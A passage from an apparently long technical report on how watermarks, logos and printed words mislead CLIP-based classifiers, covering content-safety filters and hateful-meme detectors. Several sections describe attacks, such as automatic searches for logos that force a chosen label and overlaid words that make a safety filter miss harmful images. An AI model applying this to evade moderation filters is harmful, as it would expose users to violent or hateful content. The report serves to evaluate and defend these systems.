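Li and colleagues conclude that CLIP also relies on the watermark, and they found watermarked images of cartons in LAION from which it could have learned to do so. But the evidence is much weaker for CLIP than for ResNet-50. ImageNet's evaluation set has 50 photographs per class, so a gain of 12 points is six photographs. CLIP's average probability for "carton" barely rose, so confusion with cartons can't explain much of its 4-point loss in overall accuracy. Most of that loss probably comes from the lettering covering the picture or disturbing it in other ways.

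The last column shows that, for the LAION-2B model, the probability of "carton" rose by 12 points on real cartons. Photographs of cartons are only one in 1,000, so they account for about 0.012 of the 0.03-point average rise, or some 40%. As the invented example would suggest, the watermark mainly helps make "carton" the top label when the picture already looks like a carton.

### The shape of the letters and what they mean

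Li and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 with other watermarks. The results are in the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*.

| Watermark | Change in overall accuracy | Change on carton photographs |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" in Chinese, three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| "One two three four five six" in Chinese | −6.1 | +22 |
| "Shortcut" in Korean, twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| "Shortcut" in Japanese | −2.7 | +18 |
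| "Shortcut" in English | −6.4 | +8 |
| The letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| "Shortcut" in Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |

The meaning of the word clearly doesn't matter here, because translations of one word gave gains on cartons of anywhere from 4 to 40 points. This is unsurprising for a classifier trained without captions. Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters and not its content. The table supports a slightly different conclusion, since the English and Arabic watermarks were just as present and hardly helped. The gains seem to depend on how closely the strokes resemble those on the original carton photographs. The Chinese numerals, which have simple shapes, worked much less well than the more intricate characters.

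There is no such comparison for CLIP. Because CLIP can connect a written word with the thing it names, a watermark could affect it both as a familiar pattern and as a word. A stock site's name that includes "stock" or "dreams" might affect it in both ways.

### Truck logos and hospital labels

The text logo on some photographs of garbage trucks gives clearer evidence that CLIP uses such marks. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) added a similar logo to all 400 test photographs of trucks. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, while the accuracy of three comparison models fell by 0.6 points or less.

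CLIP made 78 errors on the photographs with logos, and in 43 of these (55.1%) it mistook another type of truck for a garbage truck. Fewer than 15% of the other models' errors were of this type. This suggests that the logo did more than hide part of the picture, since that alone should have spread the wrong answers more evenly.

Kauffmann and colleagues could also remove the effect by switching off the channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. With five channels off, accuracy was 85.2% without the logo and 85.0% with it. Switching off 20 made the two equal at 81.2%, but accuracy fell because the model also lost information it used to identify the trucks.

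Their other example is a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays using features from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and captions. Its accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative scans, but its error rate on negative scans differed sharply between the two sources of the data. It correctly classified every scan from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all of which were negative. In the other source, a more varied public collection, it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative scans.

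The researchers traced this partly to labels and annotations printed on the scans. Negative NIH scans had similar marks in the upper right corner, and the classifier used these as evidence against COVID-19. Negative scans from the other collection didn't have them. The test set had only 25 negative scans from that collection, so the 40% error rate represents ten errors, and the two sources surely differed in other ways. Still, nobody would notice the problem from the overall accuracy.

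Learning from captions doesn't always make models rely more on marks in images. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) assigned a symbol to each of five labels and stamped the symbols on chest X-rays, so that about 81% of training images had the correct ones and 9% had the wrong ones. Models that had learned from images and text together relied less on the symbols. A plausible reason is that medical text describes the findings in an X-ray, whereas a web caption may describe whatever the logo identifies.

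### Searching for logos that change a label

*SLANT* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic search for logos that lead a model to choose a particular label. The researchers used CLIP to select the 1% of CC12M images that most resembled logos, about 87,000 in all. In a check of 200, about 2% were not logos. The program then pasted each logo in the top left corner of a set of test images, counted how often the model chose the target label, and kept the 50 logos that produced it most often. One of the researchers removed any that actually showed the target, such as a drawing of a traffic light.

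The search kept returning Apple's logo for "iPod" and logos with similar colours for "traffic light". One of the latter, for a migrant education programme, made CLIP label a parking meter as a traffic light. Accuracy on ImageNet fell substantially as the researchers added up to four of these logos, one in each corner of the image.

In another test, the models had to choose between pairs of adjectives, such as "greedy" and "generous", for photographs of faces. An Adidas logo pushed the choice towards "greedy". With four selected logos, the two CLIP models chose the negative word nearly every time. A face doesn't show whether someone is greedy, so these choices can't be scored as right or wrong. This may also be why a logo can sway them so easily.

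These results depend heavily on how the logos were selected, since logos drawn at random from the same bank made little difference in any of the tests. Most logos are therefore harmless to most labels, and the risk comes from the few that happen to match. An ordinary user would rarely encounter one of these by accident, but an attacker only needs to be able to query the model many times to find one.

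Qraitem and colleagues tested two remedies that need no retraining. The first averages the model's output over ten crops of the image, some of which leave the logo out. The second finds logos with a separate detector and blacks them out. Cropping generally worked better on ImageNet, where the object fills only part of the picture. Neither remedy restored the original performance in every case.

### Comparing letters with graphic marks

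Many logos contain words, so the *SLANT* results don't show whether CLIP responds to the lettering or to the design. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) separated the two by using text recognition to sort their marks into text alone, graphics with text, and graphics without text. They also removed any text that exactly matched a label. The tasks were to identify gender, age, smiling, aircraft models and countries.

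To rule out errors caused only by hiding part of the picture, the researchers put a blank patch where the mark would go and kept only the images that the model still labelled correctly. An attack succeeded if the model chose the target label when the mark replaced the patch. They measured success on images that they hadn't used in the search.

Text alone worked best at misleading the models, followed by graphics with text and then graphics without text. Success rates reached 90% in some set-ups and came close to 100% when text was combined with a graphic. OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable model tested, while SigLIP and LLaVA did moderately better. Larger CLIP encoders were more easily misled by text than smaller ones. A model trained on DataComp did only slightly better than one trained on LAION.

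Lettering has a stronger effect on CLIP, but pictures without lettering can also mislead it. CLIP associated red and white designs with "Japan" and brown logos with "brown hair". Covering all the text in an image would not remove these cues.

The advantage of text may be smaller for ordinary watermarks than this ranking suggests. The successful texts included "senors" for "senior" and "J^P^N" for "Japan", which are closer to misspelled labels than to unrelated text. The graphics with text included a "Japan Cloud" logo. A fairer test of watermarks would use text that doesn't resemble any label, since most stock agencies' names don't.

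Because the texts don't exactly match the label names, a filter that looks for those names would miss them. Qraitem and colleagues instead tried describing the marks in the labels, similar to writing "a dog with the word 'cat' on it". This reduced attack success rates by up to 15% and helped least against graphics without text, which are hard to describe in a few words.

### Finding and filtering watermarks

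Filters designed for printed captions remove few watermarks. Text matching usually keeps a watermarked image because the caption doesn't repeat the watermark's words, and T-MARS keeps good photographs with their watermarks intact. This may be acceptable for training a classifier, but an image generator learns to reproduce what is in its training images, including the watermarks.

For this reason, LAION-5B includes a separately trained classifier's estimate of the probability that each image has a watermark. Users can choose their own cut-off. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION data, dropped images with a probability of 0.5 or more, but only in the later stages of training version 1.

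Even a fairly good detector misses many watermarks. Suppose 60,000 of a million images have a watermark, and the detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean images. These rates are invented.

| | With watermark | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 48,000 | 47,000 |
| Kept | 12,000 | 893,000 |

Almost half of the removed images had no watermark. Many of these would probably show signs, posters and packages, because the detector has to tell watermarks from other lettering. The share of watermarked images falls from 6% to 1.3%, but the 12,000 that remain won't be a random selection. If the detector is bad at recognising one agency's faint or unusual mark, most of them could come from that agency, and a generator would still be trained on the same design thousands of times. Anyone checking a detector should therefore measure its misses separately for each common watermark.

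Watermarks can be rare in a dataset overall but common in one class. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) gives an older example from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, where 15% to 20% of the horse photographs had watermarks and classifiers learned to use them to recognise horses.

### Generators that reproduce watermarks

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion learns by restoring training images after a program has added noise to them. Watermarks are easy to restore because they have the same design each time and often sit in the same place, while the people and scenery behind them change. If 20% of the training images captioned like news photographs have an agency's watermark, a model that has learned its data well should draw something like that watermark on about 20% of its own "news photographs", even if the prompt doesn't mention it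 and CLIP doesn't read it.

Getty Images, which owns the stock agency iStock, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in the High Court in London. Part of its case was that the model generated images bearing Getty's trade marks. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) on 4 November 2025.

According to Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability*, the expert witnesses agreed that the watermarks, some of them distorted, appeared because Stable Diffusion had trained on images that contained them. Stability accepted that their appearance was "non-trivial" in the version 1.x models. These were less carefully tuned than the later models, which include versions 2.x, XL and, despite its number, 1.6.

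Stability also argued that Getty had obtained its examples with contrived prompts and needed to show that watermarks appeared in normal use. The judge agreed to consider whether any UK user had ever received a watermarked image from any version, which is much easier to prove than how often watermarks appear.

Getty won this part of the case only narrowly. Katten's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the findings covered particular images with "iStock" and "Getty Images" watermarks from early versions of the model. Some had marks identical to iStock's, but the judge found only one example that infringed Getty's own mark, according to Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025). Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) says the outcome depended on the model version, how users accessed the model and the type of watermark.

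Stable Diffusion may have drawn Getty's mark more than once, even though the court found only a single example. The court was judging the images put before it under trade mark law, and a distorted watermark may be obvious to a viewer without meeting the legal test. It is also unclear why watermarks became less common after version 1.x, since better filtering of the training data and later tuning could both have helped.

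A legible "iStock" on a generated picture is good evidence that iStock's images were in the training data, but it doesn't identify which photographs they were or show that the model can reproduce them. A model can learn a mark that recurs across many thousands of images without being able to reproduce any one of them. Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) reports that the court rejected Getty's secondary copyright claim because the model's weights don't store the original photographs.

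## Content-safety classifiers: overlaid words as a cause of misses and false alarms

Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to screen finished images before users see them. Dataset builders and online platforms use similar classifiers to find sexual, violent or hateful images. Words in an image can cause both misses and false alarms because the classifier receives only an embedding, which already combines the effects of the picture and the lettering.

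### Three classifiers built on CLIP embeddings

LAION built a detector for images that are "not safe for work" (NSFW), mostly sexual ones. According to LAION's *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022), it takes a ViT-L/14 image embedding and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means NSFW. The network is very small. The version in NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw* has about 214,000 learned values and passes the embedding's 768 numbers through layers of 64, 512 and 256 units to a single output. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that LAION used the detector to remove 176 million images, about 3% of LAION-5B, to make the release safer.

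The Stable Diffusion safety checker has no trained network of its own. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its design from the public code. It compares the image's embedding with 17 fixed text embeddings c₁ to c₁₇, each with its own threshold, and blacks out the image if any similarity is too high:

block x if s(x, cₖ) > θₖ for at least one k

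All 17 concepts refer to nudity or sexual content, so the checker does not screen for violence. Three further "special care" concepts refer to children, and if an image is close to any of them, the program lowers all 17 thresholds.

Q16 covers a wider range of harmful content. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, named it after a question about offensive or threatening content in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets. They encoded sentences such as "This image is about something positive" with CLIP, then adjusted the two embeddings, leaving CLIP unchanged, to separate 962 photographs that people had rated morally bad from 712 rated good. Q16 returns a probability for each class. With ViT-B/16, it classified 96.3% of held-out photographs correctly.

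Q16 is equivalent to the linear moderation classifier described earlier, with no offset. Write z₋ and z₊ for its "bad" and "good" embeddings and scale every vector to length 1. Q16 then flags an image if

(z₋ − z₊) · f(x) > 0

so its weights w are simply z₋ − z₊. The safety checker amounts to 17 linear classifiers joined by "or". LAION's detector has hidden layers, so no single set of weights applies to every image, but a linear formula still approximates the effect of a small change in the embedding.

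### How one word hides a picture and another condemns it

If a printed word moves the embedding by δ, a linear classifier's output changes by w · δ. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a violence classifier has weights w = (10, −6), and three words have these invented effects:

| Printed word | Shift δ | Change in output, w · δ |
|---|---|---|
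| "Birthday" | (−0.05, 0.10) | −1.1 |
| "Blood" | (0.09, −0.05) | +1.2 |
| "Lighthouse" | (0.06, 0.10) | 0 |

A photograph of an assault scores 0.8 without text but −0.3 with "birthday" written on it, so the classifier misses it. A health notice showing a smiling nurse scores −0.9 without its text but 0.3 with the word "blood", as in "Give blood", which causes a false alarm. The classifier could also flag a news photograph or film poster because of a word like "murder". Adding "lighthouse" moves the embedding slightly further than "birthday" or "blood" does, but in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's score.

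The safety checker should respond differently from Q16 because it has no "harmless" concept. A printed word can get an image blocked by raising any one of the 17 similarities above its threshold. To cause a miss, a word must lower every similarity that was above its threshold. In the earlier example, printing "pizza" on a photograph of a dog raised the "pizza" score by 0.12 and lowered the "dog" score by 0.04. Only a drop like the one for "dog" could make the safety checker miss an image. With Q16, a pleasant word could also cause a miss by bringing the image closer to the "good" embedding.

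Words about children could cause false alarms indirectly, by triggering the lower thresholds. The checker also makes mistakes unrelated to text in the image. Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked eight of them. It blocked none when they replaced his name in the prompt with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". CLIP had placed pictures of Trump close to the "NSFW" concept. It is unknown whether his printed name would have the same effect.

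### Why moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem

An operator who sees too many misses can lower the threshold, but this causes more false alarms. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless images follow bell curves with means of 2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overlaid words shift these scores as shown in the table above.

| Images | Flagged at a threshold of 0 | Flagged at a threshold of −1.1 |
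|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no text | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful, with "birthday" | 81.6% | 97.7% |
| Harmless, no text | 2.3% | 18.4% |
| Harmless, with "blood" | 21.2% | 61.8% |

A single threshold can't correct for words that push scores in opposite directions. Lowering the threshold to −1.1 restores the original miss rate for harmful images with "birthday" on them, but the classifier then flags 18.4% of harmless images without text and most harmless images with "blood" on them. Raising the threshold enough to stop flagging the health notices would let more harmful images through.

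A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms, because most collections contain far more harmless images than harmful ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 images are harmful and no image has text, a threshold of 0 catches 977 of the harmful images and wrongly flags about 2,250 harmless ones.

NVIDIA's data-curation software still includes a detector like LAION's, and NVIDIA advises users to review a sample of scores before choosing a threshold. A random sample may contain few images with sensitive words, so users should separately check images that contain text.

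### What robustness tests have measured

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared all three classifiers on the same images. They used 158 keywords to find real photographs in LAION-5B and AI-generated images in Lexica, an online gallery. Three of the researchers labelled the images, and those they judged unsafe fell into 11 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. They removed 2,786 images they couldn't label, such as those that were blurry or had unidentifiable text, which left 10,146. The labellers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47 (1 is perfect agreement).

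The F1 column in the next table combines precision (the share of flagged images that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful images that the classifier flags). The other columns give the share of real photographs that each classifier still labelled correctly after small pixel changes, counting only photographs it had labelled correctly before the changes.

| Classifier | F1 | Correct after random noise | Correct after the most damaging pixel changes |
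|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 0.74 (sexual) | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.79 (sexual) | 100% | 0.0% |
| Q16 | 0.48 to 0.78 (nine categories) | 100% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA, a vision-language model | 0.78 (sexual) | 94.5% | 45.8% |

Random noise barely affected the CLIP-based classifiers, but changes designed to cause errors succeeded nearly every time. The safety checker also had a lower F1 on generated images (0.73), which it is meant to screen, than on real photographs (0.83).

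The LAION detector did much better in tests by Croce and colleagues than in UnsafeBench, probably because their test images were clearer cases, either explicit or neutral.

| Detector | Safe images, unaltered | Unsafe images, unaltered | Safe images, altered | Unsafe images, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 13.1% | 28.2% |
| Robust CLIP encoder | 92.2% | 98.4% | 56.4% | 82.8% |
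| Both, flagging if either does | 89.6% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 91.0% |

The percentages are the shares classified correctly. The alterations changed each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, and the researchers calculated them without using the detector's own network.

None of these figures measures the effect of readable words. A printed word is visible to people and changes a small area by much more than 3%. The word affects the embedding because CLIP has learned to read, whereas the calculated changes exploit weaknesses that have no meaning to a person. A classifier could therefore resist calculated changes but fail on printed words, or the reverse.

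### The missing test of overlaid words

Few studies have measured how overlaid words affect safety classifiers, and none appears to have added ordinary words to both harmful and harmless images and counted the misses and false alarms. Concern about CLIP-based detectors of hateful content inspired *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), but its experiments used ordinary ImageNet classes. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) studied how errors vary with gender, skin tone and age, and found that three classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. A test of overlaid words would have to compare versions of the same photograph, or differences like these could distort the result.

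Schramowski and colleagues report that Q16 flagged 40,501 of about 1.3 million ImageNet images, including a file and a pay phone with offensive writing on them. The writing may be why those images were flagged, but the researchers didn't test this by covering it and scoring the images again. Many other flagged images showed gas masks, guillotines or revolvers, which most people would accept in a dataset of objects. The researchers advise against removing flagged images automatically and intend Q16 to help people review a dataset.

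The labelling experiments described earlier make it likely that words affect these classifiers, but they don't show how often. Many explicit photographs may score so far above the threshold that one word makes no difference. A word would more easily cause a false alarm on a harmless poster that already scores just below the threshold.

### When the words themselves are harmful

Sometimes the lettering is the harmful part of an image. A classifier should flag a cartoon panda holding a sign with a slur on it, even though the drawing is harmless. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) asked image generators to draw scenes that included offensive words, then tested three ways of detecting the results. The table shows the share of images each method flagged. The figures for Infinity come from a longer version of the paper (2025).

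| Generator | MultiHeaded detector | Stable Diffusion checker | Text recognition and toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16.2% | 46.5% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14.0% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| Infinity | 9.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SDXL | 6.6% | 27.5% | 49.7% |

Kumar and colleagues attribute the safety checker's partial success to CLIP's ability to connect images with text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the MultiHeaded detector also uses CLIP embeddings and caught far fewer images. The checker probably did better because it compares images with the embeddings of sexual words and phrases, while MultiHeaded was trained on labelled pictures. The checker might have flagged even more if its concepts had included insults and slurs.

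The experiment doesn't show how much the words raised the flagging rate, because Kumar and colleagues don't report how often the checker flagged similar images with harmless words. Their dataset pairs each offensive word with a harmless alternative, so this would be easy to test. Some apparent misses may also be images in which the generator failed to draw a legible word. In a user study, participants recognised the offensive content in only about 79% of the images made from offensive prompts.

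Text recognition outperformed the other methods on images from every generator, but it failed on misspelled words that people could still recognise. It worked best on images from FLUX, which produces the clearest lettering, and worst on those from SDXL.

The scenery in an image can also form a harmful message, without any ordinary lettering. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) tested six moderation classifiers on 1,571 AI-generated optical illusions with hateful messages or symbols hidden in them. One classifier recognised 20.9% of the hidden hate speech and 24.5% of the hidden symbols, and most of the others detected almost none. The comparison set had only 23 images of plainly written hate speech, so it gives a rough idea of how the classifiers handle ordinary text.

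### Judging the picture and the words separately

An operator can address both problems by covering the text before scoring the picture, and using another classifier to judge the words. With perfect masking, the earlier examples would come out like this:

| Image | Score with text | Score with text masked | Words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault, with "birthday" | −0.3, passes | 0.8, flagged | Harmless |
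| Health notice, with "blood" | 0.3, flagged | −0.9, passes | Harmless |
| Cartoon panda, with a slur | Varies | Passes | Harmful |

Flagging an image if either the masked picture or the words are harmful gives the right answer in all three cases. Using the higher of the two picture scores would also catch the assault, but would still wrongly flag the health notice. Masking the words without checking them separately would miss the slur.

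This method needs a text detector, a recogniser and at least one more run of the image encoder. The extra processing matters most for classifiers that work from stored embeddings, as NVIDIA's does, because the operator would have to return to the original images. Masking can also cover the harmful part of a picture if text lies across it. T-MARS used masked scoring to choose training data, but no one appears to have published a test of it on a safety classifier.

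Some words are harmful only in certain contexts. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "yellow fever", which names a disease on a hospital sign but can be an offensive sexual remark beside pictures of people from certain groups. A toxicity classifier that receives only the words can't tell these uses apart, and masking the text separates it from the picture needed to interpret it.

### Encoders that resist small pixel changes

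Croce and colleagues' robust encoder helped against pixel changes but probably wouldn't help against readable words. They trained it to give a slightly altered image the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one. If the original CLIP responds to the word "birthday" on a photograph, the robust encoder learns to respond to it too. The images they reconstructed from the robust embeddings alone included small details such as text.

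Combining the robust encoder with LAION's detector raised the share of altered unsafe images caught from 28.2% to 91.0%, but false alarms on unaltered safe images also rose, from 1.8% to 10.4%. That is slightly more than the two detectors' separate false-alarm rates added together, so the tests must have used different images or settings. The increase may be acceptable when filtering a dataset of billions of images, but it would be a greater concern for a platform that deletes users' photographs.

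Another option is to make the encoder less sensitive to written words, which *Dyslexify* (2025) does by suppressing the parts of CLIP that respond to text, without further training. In a safety classifier, this should reduce errors caused by misleading words, but the classifier might miss slurs it would otherwise have caught.

### Vision-language moderators and their costs

Newer moderation systems often use a language model that accepts images. The operator can describe a rule in words, and the model can in principle consider a sign's wording together with the scene around it. In UnsafeBench, OpenAI's GPT-4V had the highest overall F1, at 0.71, but its results depended on the prompt, and its F1 fell to 0.61 with the simplest one. When checking for hateful images, it missed 14.4% of them and wrongly flagged 42.5% of harmless images, compared with 30.6% and 16.6% for Q16.

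Classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes. At that price, classifying all of LAION-5B would cost well over $100 million. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4V, so current costs will differ, but running a large model on every image still takes far more computation than applying a small network to a stored embedding.

Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned the open model LLaVA on their own images. The fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.84 on their test set and averaged 0.84 on five outside datasets. A set of simple linear classifiers on CLIP embeddings scored slightly higher on the same test set, at 0.86, but averaged 0.75 on the outside datasets. The larger model therefore did better only on unfamiliar kinds of images.

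*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a smaller moderator from Google, with 4 billion parameters. It takes an image and one written policy, and scores the image by how likely the model is to answer "yes" when asked whether the image breaks the policy. The operator can set the threshold, but each additional policy needs another request. On Google's own test of about 500 images for violence, ShieldGemma 2 had a precision of 80.3% and a recall of 90.4%. GPT-4o mini caught every violent image but had a precision of 40.2%. About 32% of the images were violent, so GPT-4o mini must have flagged roughly 70% of the non-violent ones, compared with about 10% for ShieldGemma 2.

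These tests don't measure sensitivity to misleading words either. ShieldGemma 2 is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3, which was more easily misled by text than two other model families in the multiple-choice tests described earlier. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents another moderation model, warns that the usual benchmarks are becoming saturated and don't reflect the variety of images online. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a moderation model can handle overlaid words.

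An operator could reduce the cost by using a small classifier first and sending only doubtful images to a larger model. Sending every image with text would save less than half the cost on a collection like LAION-2B, where over half the images contain text. It would be cheaper to send only images whose classification changes when the text is masked. But this rule would miss a harmless picture and harmless words that are offensive together, if the small classifier passes the image both with and without the text. Many hateful memes work this way. Google's developers say such harm is also beyond the scope of ShieldGemma 2. Some classifiers built for hateful memes receive the caption as separate text in addition to the image.

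## Hateful meme classifiers: what happens when the caption is edited

In a meme, the words printed on the picture are part of the message. A photograph of a skunk and the sentence "love the way you smell today" are each harmless, but together they make an insult. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) uses this mild example in place of real hate speech.

A meme classifier often receives the caption twice. The image encoder receives it as pixels, and a text encoder receives a transcript, which comes from text recognition or from the dataset. An edit to the lettering can affect the two copies differently. For example, slightly blurring the letters may barely change the image encoder's output but cause errors in the transcript.

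### The Hateful Memes dataset and its confounders

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a dataset of 10,000 memes. They recreated real memes with stock photographs, which gave them clear licences and an exact transcript of every caption. They left out memes with slurs, because those could be identified as hateful from the words alone. For each hateful meme, they looked for "benign confounders", the smallest changes to the text or the picture that would make it harmless. In the skunk example, one confounder replaces the skunk with roses, and another changes the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell".

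These pairs show that a classifier should sometimes change its label when someone edits a meme. A robustness test must therefore separate edits that preserve the meme's meaning from edits that alter it. The table compares two poor classifiers on versions of one hateful meme.

| Version | Correct verdict | Classifier that always answers "hateful" | Classifier that uses only the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
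| Original | Hateful | Right | Right |
| Slightly blurred picture, same transcript | Hateful | Right | Right |
| Text confounder | Harmless | Wrong | Right |
| Image confounder | Harmless | Wrong | Wrong |

A classifier that ignores the meme altogether and one that ignores the picture both look perfectly robust if the test includes only the blurred picture. Adding the confounders to the test reveals both problems.

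Half of the memes in the 1,000-meme test set are hateful, and 40% are confounders, split equally between the two kinds. A classifier that used only the text labelled 62.8% of the memes correctly. The best of the original models that used both text and picture got 69.5% right, and people got 84.7%.

The confounders may still leave models a shortcut. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) found that most of the text confounders simply describe the picture. A model could learn that a caption matching its picture is usually harmless, and CLIP embeddings are well suited to measuring this match. A high score on this dataset may therefore overstate how well a CLIP-based model understands insults.

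### How Hate-CLIPper combines the two embeddings

Another example from Kiela and colleagues shows why a classifier needs to combine the picture and the text. Let u be 1 for a picture of an empty desert and −1 for a picture of a crowd. Let v be 1 for the caption "look how many people love you" and −1 if "hate" replaces "love".

| Picture | Caption | u × v | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | "love" | 1 | Mean |
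| Crowd | "love" | −1 | Harmless |
| Desert | "hate" | −1 | Harmless |
| Crowd | "hate" | 1 | Mean |

The original example does not include the last row. No weighted sum au + bv can separate the mean memes from the harmless ones. The mean memes score a + b and −(a + b), and the harmless ones score a − b and −(a − b), so both pairs are centred on zero. The product u × v does separate them.

Kumar and Nandakumar (2022), in *Hate-CLIPper*, built a classifier on products of this kind. It uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 model without changing its weights. Small trainable layers convert the image embedding into a vector p and the transcript's embedding into a vector q, each with 1,024 numbers. The program then multiplies every entry of p by every entry of q:

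Rⱼₖ = pⱼ qₖ

This gives about a million products, which a small neural network uses to classify the meme. A lighter version keeps only the 1,024 products pⱼqⱼ, which pair entries in the same position. This can work because the trainable layers can learn to put related features of the picture and the text in matching positions.

The next table gives the best result for each design. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a random hateful meme scores higher than a random harmless one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the score threshold for flagging a meme, which sets the balance between missed hateful memes and false alarms.

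| Input to the final network | Trainable values | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Both vectors, joined end to end | 8.1 million | 83.8 |
| All products | 1.1 billion | 85.1 |
| Products of matching positions | 5 million | 85.8 |

The products helped only a little, probably because a network that receives the joined vectors can learn similar combinations itself. Kumar and Nandakumar point out that Hate-CLIPper's AUROC of 85.8 is higher than the human AUROC of 82.65. But when Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran Hate-CLIPper for *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, its accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 84.7% for people.

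### Removing the printed caption during training

Kumar and Nandakumar also tried training Hate-CLIPper on pictures without their printed captions. They found the lettering with a text detector, then either covered it with an average colour or filled it in to match the background. They report that this left the results unchanged or made them slightly worse, but they give no figures.

The model still received the transcript, so masking removed only one of its two copies of the caption. The trial suggests that the copy printed in the image adds little when the transcript is exact, as it always is in this dataset. Kumar and Nandakumar didn't edit any captions to see whether the classifications changed, so the trial doesn't test robustness. On a platform, masking would make the classifier depend entirely on text recognition for the caption.

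### The 2020 gray-box study

*Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (Evtimov, Howes and colleagues, 2020) tested edits meant to change how a classifier labels a meme without changing the meme's meaning. In a gray box attack, the attacker knows only part of the system, such as its training data. The six models tested were early baselines for the Hateful Memes dataset, and none used CLIP.

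The researchers counted only memes that a model had classified correctly before the edit:

flip rate = (memes right before and wrong after) / (memes right before)

| What the attacker knows | Picture edited | Transcript edited |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the system | 5% to 8% | 9% to 15% |
| The training data | 44% on average | 16% to 19% |
| The whole model | Up to 98% | About 25% to 30% |

The models were right only 59% to 63% of the time before the edits. Replacing their verdicts with coin tosses would give a flip rate of 50%, only slightly above the 44% that the edits caused. Editing both the picture and the transcript with knowledge of the training data raised the flip rate to 73% for the worst-affected model.

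The picture edits look more powerful, but the comparison is uneven because a picture edit can adjust every pixel slightly, while these transcript edits changed only some of the characters. Random transcript edits with no limit on the number of characters changed also flipped about 25% to 30% of verdicts, but they left the text unreadable, which Evtimov and colleagues acknowledge breaks their rule about preserving the meaning.

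The edits also changed only the transcript and left the words in the image untouched, whereas editing the lettering on a real meme would change both. A CLIP-based classifier might do better in this test than on real edits because it could still read the original words in the picture.

### HateProof: reading the text again after the edit

In *HateProof*, Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023) made the test more realistic by running text recognition on every edited meme. They used VisualBERT and UNITER, which process words together with features from an object detector, and a simpler model that joins features from the text encoder RoBERTa and the image classifier ResNet. None of these models uses CLIP either.

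They applied nine edits to three datasets: Hateful Memes, HarMeme (memes about COVID-19 and US politics) and MAMI (misogynistic memes). Three edits added a small unrelated word or degraded the lettering, five degraded the whole picture, and one combined an added word with picture noise. The table shows macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes. Each figure is a mean over the three models, calculated for this report.

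| Dataset | Before | Text edits | Picture edits | Combined edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMI | 85.2 | 84.5 | 79.9 | 75.8 |
| Hateful Memes | 62.5 | 62.9 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| HarMeme | 75.9 | 73.3 | 63.1 | 70.3 |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that picture edits are more severe than text edits. But degrading the whole picture also degrades the lettering on it, so part of the drop in performance may come from a worse transcript. Giving the model the original transcript with the degraded picture could separate the two causes.

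The abstract gives the largest drop as about 10 points, which is close to UNITER's average drop of 9.9 points across all nine edits to HarMeme. The largest drop from a single edit was 28.2 points, for VisualBERT on the same dataset. That edit heavily distorted the picture, and the researchers report no test of whether people could still understand the memes. The models appear more robust on Hateful Memes partly because they did so badly on it before any edits.

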